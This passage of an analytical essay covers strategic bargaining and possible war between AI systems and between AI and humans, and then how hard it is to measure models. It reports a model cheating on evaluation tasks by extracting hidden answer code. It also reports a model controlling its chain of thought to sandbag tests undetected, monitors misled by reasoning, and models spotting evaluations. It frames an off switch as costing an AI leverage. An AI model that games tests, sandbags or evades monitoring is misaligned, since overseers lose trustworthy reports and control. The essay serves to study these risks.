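The list also assumes that the agents dislike war. Spiteful agents may not, and Clifton suggests that training could produce them. If developers keep whichever agent does best relative to its opponents, an agent can succeed by doing well itself or by harming its opponents.

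### Why capable systems might still lack proof

Some of the obstacles Clifton describes apply to an early period when several AI systems are developing alongside each other. Systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect a rival's workings or design a successor. They would then be little better than humans at solving these problems. Or they might know how to make themselves transparent but not have time to do it, because a rival could get ahead in the meantime.

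The hidden-strength example illustrates this pressure. When each AI loses 10 units if they fight, the best procedure without verification gives each an average of 47.5 out of 100. If both could prove their strength, they could avoid every war and average 50. Suppose an AI has to rebuild itself to be able to prove its strength, and its chance of winning is 20 percentage points lower in the meantime. If A rebuilds and B doesn't, B can expect an average of 60 from attacking, so A can't get more than 40. A therefore risks losing at least 7.5 units to gain 2.5.

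A wouldn't rebuild even if it expected B to, because it could get at least 60 by exploiting B's temporary weakness. Both would be better off if they rebuilt at the same time, but neither could prove to the other that it was really rebuilding.

Human developers could create this trap long before any dispute begins. A company might choose a design that is fast and cheap but hard to inspect. If its systems later face a rival, they may have no safe time to switch to a more transparent design, which would leave them unable to prove anything about themselves, though nobody wanted that result. An opaque AI with enough time could still escape the trap by building a transparent successor while its rival watched.

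Clifton's other obstacle, which would not disappear with time, is that there may be fundamental limits on how much a complex system can prove about itself. In Clifton's example, the willingness of two distant AI civilisations to fight depends on so many factors that nobody can summarise them. The only way to find out what one of them would do is to run simulations that take a lot of computing power. Having more computing power might not help, because the systems being inspected would also grow more complex. However, an agent can sometimes show its strength without explaining itself completely, through a test against a replica of its rival's defences.

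### When one side is human

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AI systems that can reason strategically, have goals that conflict with humanity's and are about as powerful as humans. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. Goldstein argues that war is especially likely between these extremes, partly because the two sides would find it hard to judge each other's strength.

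A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AI have no earlier wars with each other to learn from, and they might fight over computer networks instead of territory. Biological weapons would be useless against software. AI systems also develop their strategies through training, so their designers don't know exactly how they will pursue a goal, and they often behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions.

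Goldstein recognises that this uncertainty needn't cause disagreement, because both sides might be equally unsure. But humans and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Bluffing may also have a larger effect when so little is known about AI capabilities. And many people might refuse to believe that an AI could win.

In Goldstein's model, war destroys a fixed share of the resources, whoever wins. If that share is a fifth and humans are certain of victory, they expect 80 per cent of the resources from war and won't settle for less. The AI then prefers war to the remaining 20 per cent if it thinks its chance of winning is above one in four. This is a plausible route to war, but it relies on human overconfidence, which is hard to reconcile with Goldstein's assumption that both sides are broadly rational.

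The commitment problem arises here too, since humanity might attack early if it expected AI systems to become much stronger. A compromise could itself shift power. For example, if an AI agreed to let humans install an off switch, it could then do little to enforce whatever they had promised in return.

Goldstein's last concern is that the two sides would lack obvious places to stop once they were fighting. Human armies have sometimes limited wars by respecting a coastline or sparing each other's cities. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. The lack of such limits would make a war more destructive, but it would also widen the bargaining range, which is the set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. It is therefore a stronger reason to think a war would be terrible than to think one is likely. Among other remedies, Goldstein suggests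 giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that there would be a border to respect.

### Which arguments carry over?

The prospects for peace depend on whether the bargaining parties are states competing to build powerful AI, two AI systems, or an AI and humanity.

| | AI against AI | AI against humans | States competing over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Possible in both directions | Humans can copy the AI, but it can't copy them | States can inspect machines more easily than intentions |
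| Binding promises | Perhaps, through code or a joint successor | Harder on the human side | As difficult as in other disputes between states |
| Different ways of reasoning | Depends on how similar the systems are | Likely | Less of a problem |
| Sudden shifts in power | Possible | Likely, towards the AI | Possible, towards the leader |
| Familiar limits on fighting | Perhaps, as both need data centres | Few | Many |

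Clifton's case for optimism applies fully only when both sides are AI systems. When an AI faces humans, the AI may be able to prove its intentions and bind itself, but the humans can't do either. The AI would have to trust them, and it might attack if it didn't.

Goldstein's argument about measuring strength applies to all three conflicts. The argument that AI systems are hard to interpret may be weaker between two AIs, since a capable AI might understand another neural network much better than people do. States would have all their usual problems with promises and would also be uncertain about each other's AI. But they could gain one advantage of software by using AI inspectors that report whether a rival is complying and delete everything else they have seen.

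### How well can outsiders measure current models?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, often describes a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating:

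| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. A rival worried about cyberattacks might reasonably focus on the largest estimate, because breaking into a test resembles an attack more than solving the test honestly does. METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, but it based this partly on scores that OpenAI had supplied. A rival on the brink of war would be less willing than METR to accept the other side's figures.

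In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Skill at tasks that software can check is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, and a war might call for both.

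Well-informed observers also interpret the evidence on AI progress very differently. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much less in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is widening. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation implies that AI will be able to fully take over its own improvement in less than a year. They disagree about the pace of progress rather than who would win a war, but Goldstein expects this kind of disagreement between humans and AI systems.

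An AI with a secret method has difficulty convincing a rival of its strength, because sharing the evidence could help the rival. AI developers face the same problem. METR spent from August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. As Mowshowitz notes, someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it might speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement.

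These cases show that human evaluators with limited access struggle to measure AI systems. Two AIs might struggle less, because they could run far more tests if they exchanged copies. But even a perfect measurement of an AI's time horizon wouldn't reveal its odds of winning a war.

### Can anyone trust what a model writes down?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers can check this text, called a chain of thought, for signs that a model intends to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called such monitoring a promising but fragile opportunity, and urged developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

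In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what their chains of thought contained. This matters for bargaining as well as safety, because an agent that can't control its chain of thought can't easily fake it. The text is then stronger evidence than an unsupported claim, but it loses that advantage once the agent can control what it writes.

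Six months later, that evidence was weaker. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. A system with this ability could hide its strength from a rival, as China hid its army in Korea.

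However, the researchers had instructed Astra to hide what it was doing. In OpenAI's other tests, it was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions and showed no sign of concealing secret reasoning inside ordinary text. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent. Better base models and some changes in architecture let them solve more problems without writing anything down, and some kinds of training can give them more control over what they write. These measures are indirect, and Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

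Reading more of a model's reasoning can make a checker less accurate. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked records of violations by another. The checker missed 19 per cent of violations when it saw only the actions, but 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The other model's reasoning may have been persuasive enough to make some violations look innocent.

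Inspecting a copy could mislead, because a copy that suspects a test may not behave like the original. In one test described in the same article, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57 to 84 per cent of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 24 per cent in real coding work. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough.

Astra may also be an early case of design lock-in. It uses a looped Transformer, an architecture that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can reason more before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried most about the precedent. If other companies copied and extended the technique, the reasoning of future models might become completely unreadable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Competition makes this difficult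 because readable reasoning can be expensive. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model that wrote more sometimes matched a larger model that wrote less. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its answer. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and all three improved. This suggests that opacity is partly a design choice. But a rival would still need evidence that the other side had used such training and hadn't later undone it.

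Studies of written reasoning can't settle whether future AI systems could prove things to each other, because such systems might examine each other's internal computations directly, and an honest one would want to be understood. The findings are more relevant to the early period that worries Clifton. OpenAI says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The ability to attack has therefore grown while one source of hard-to-fake evidence has weakened. That comparison covers two models from one company, and the monitoring tests didn't examine whether Astra could convince a rival AI of anything.
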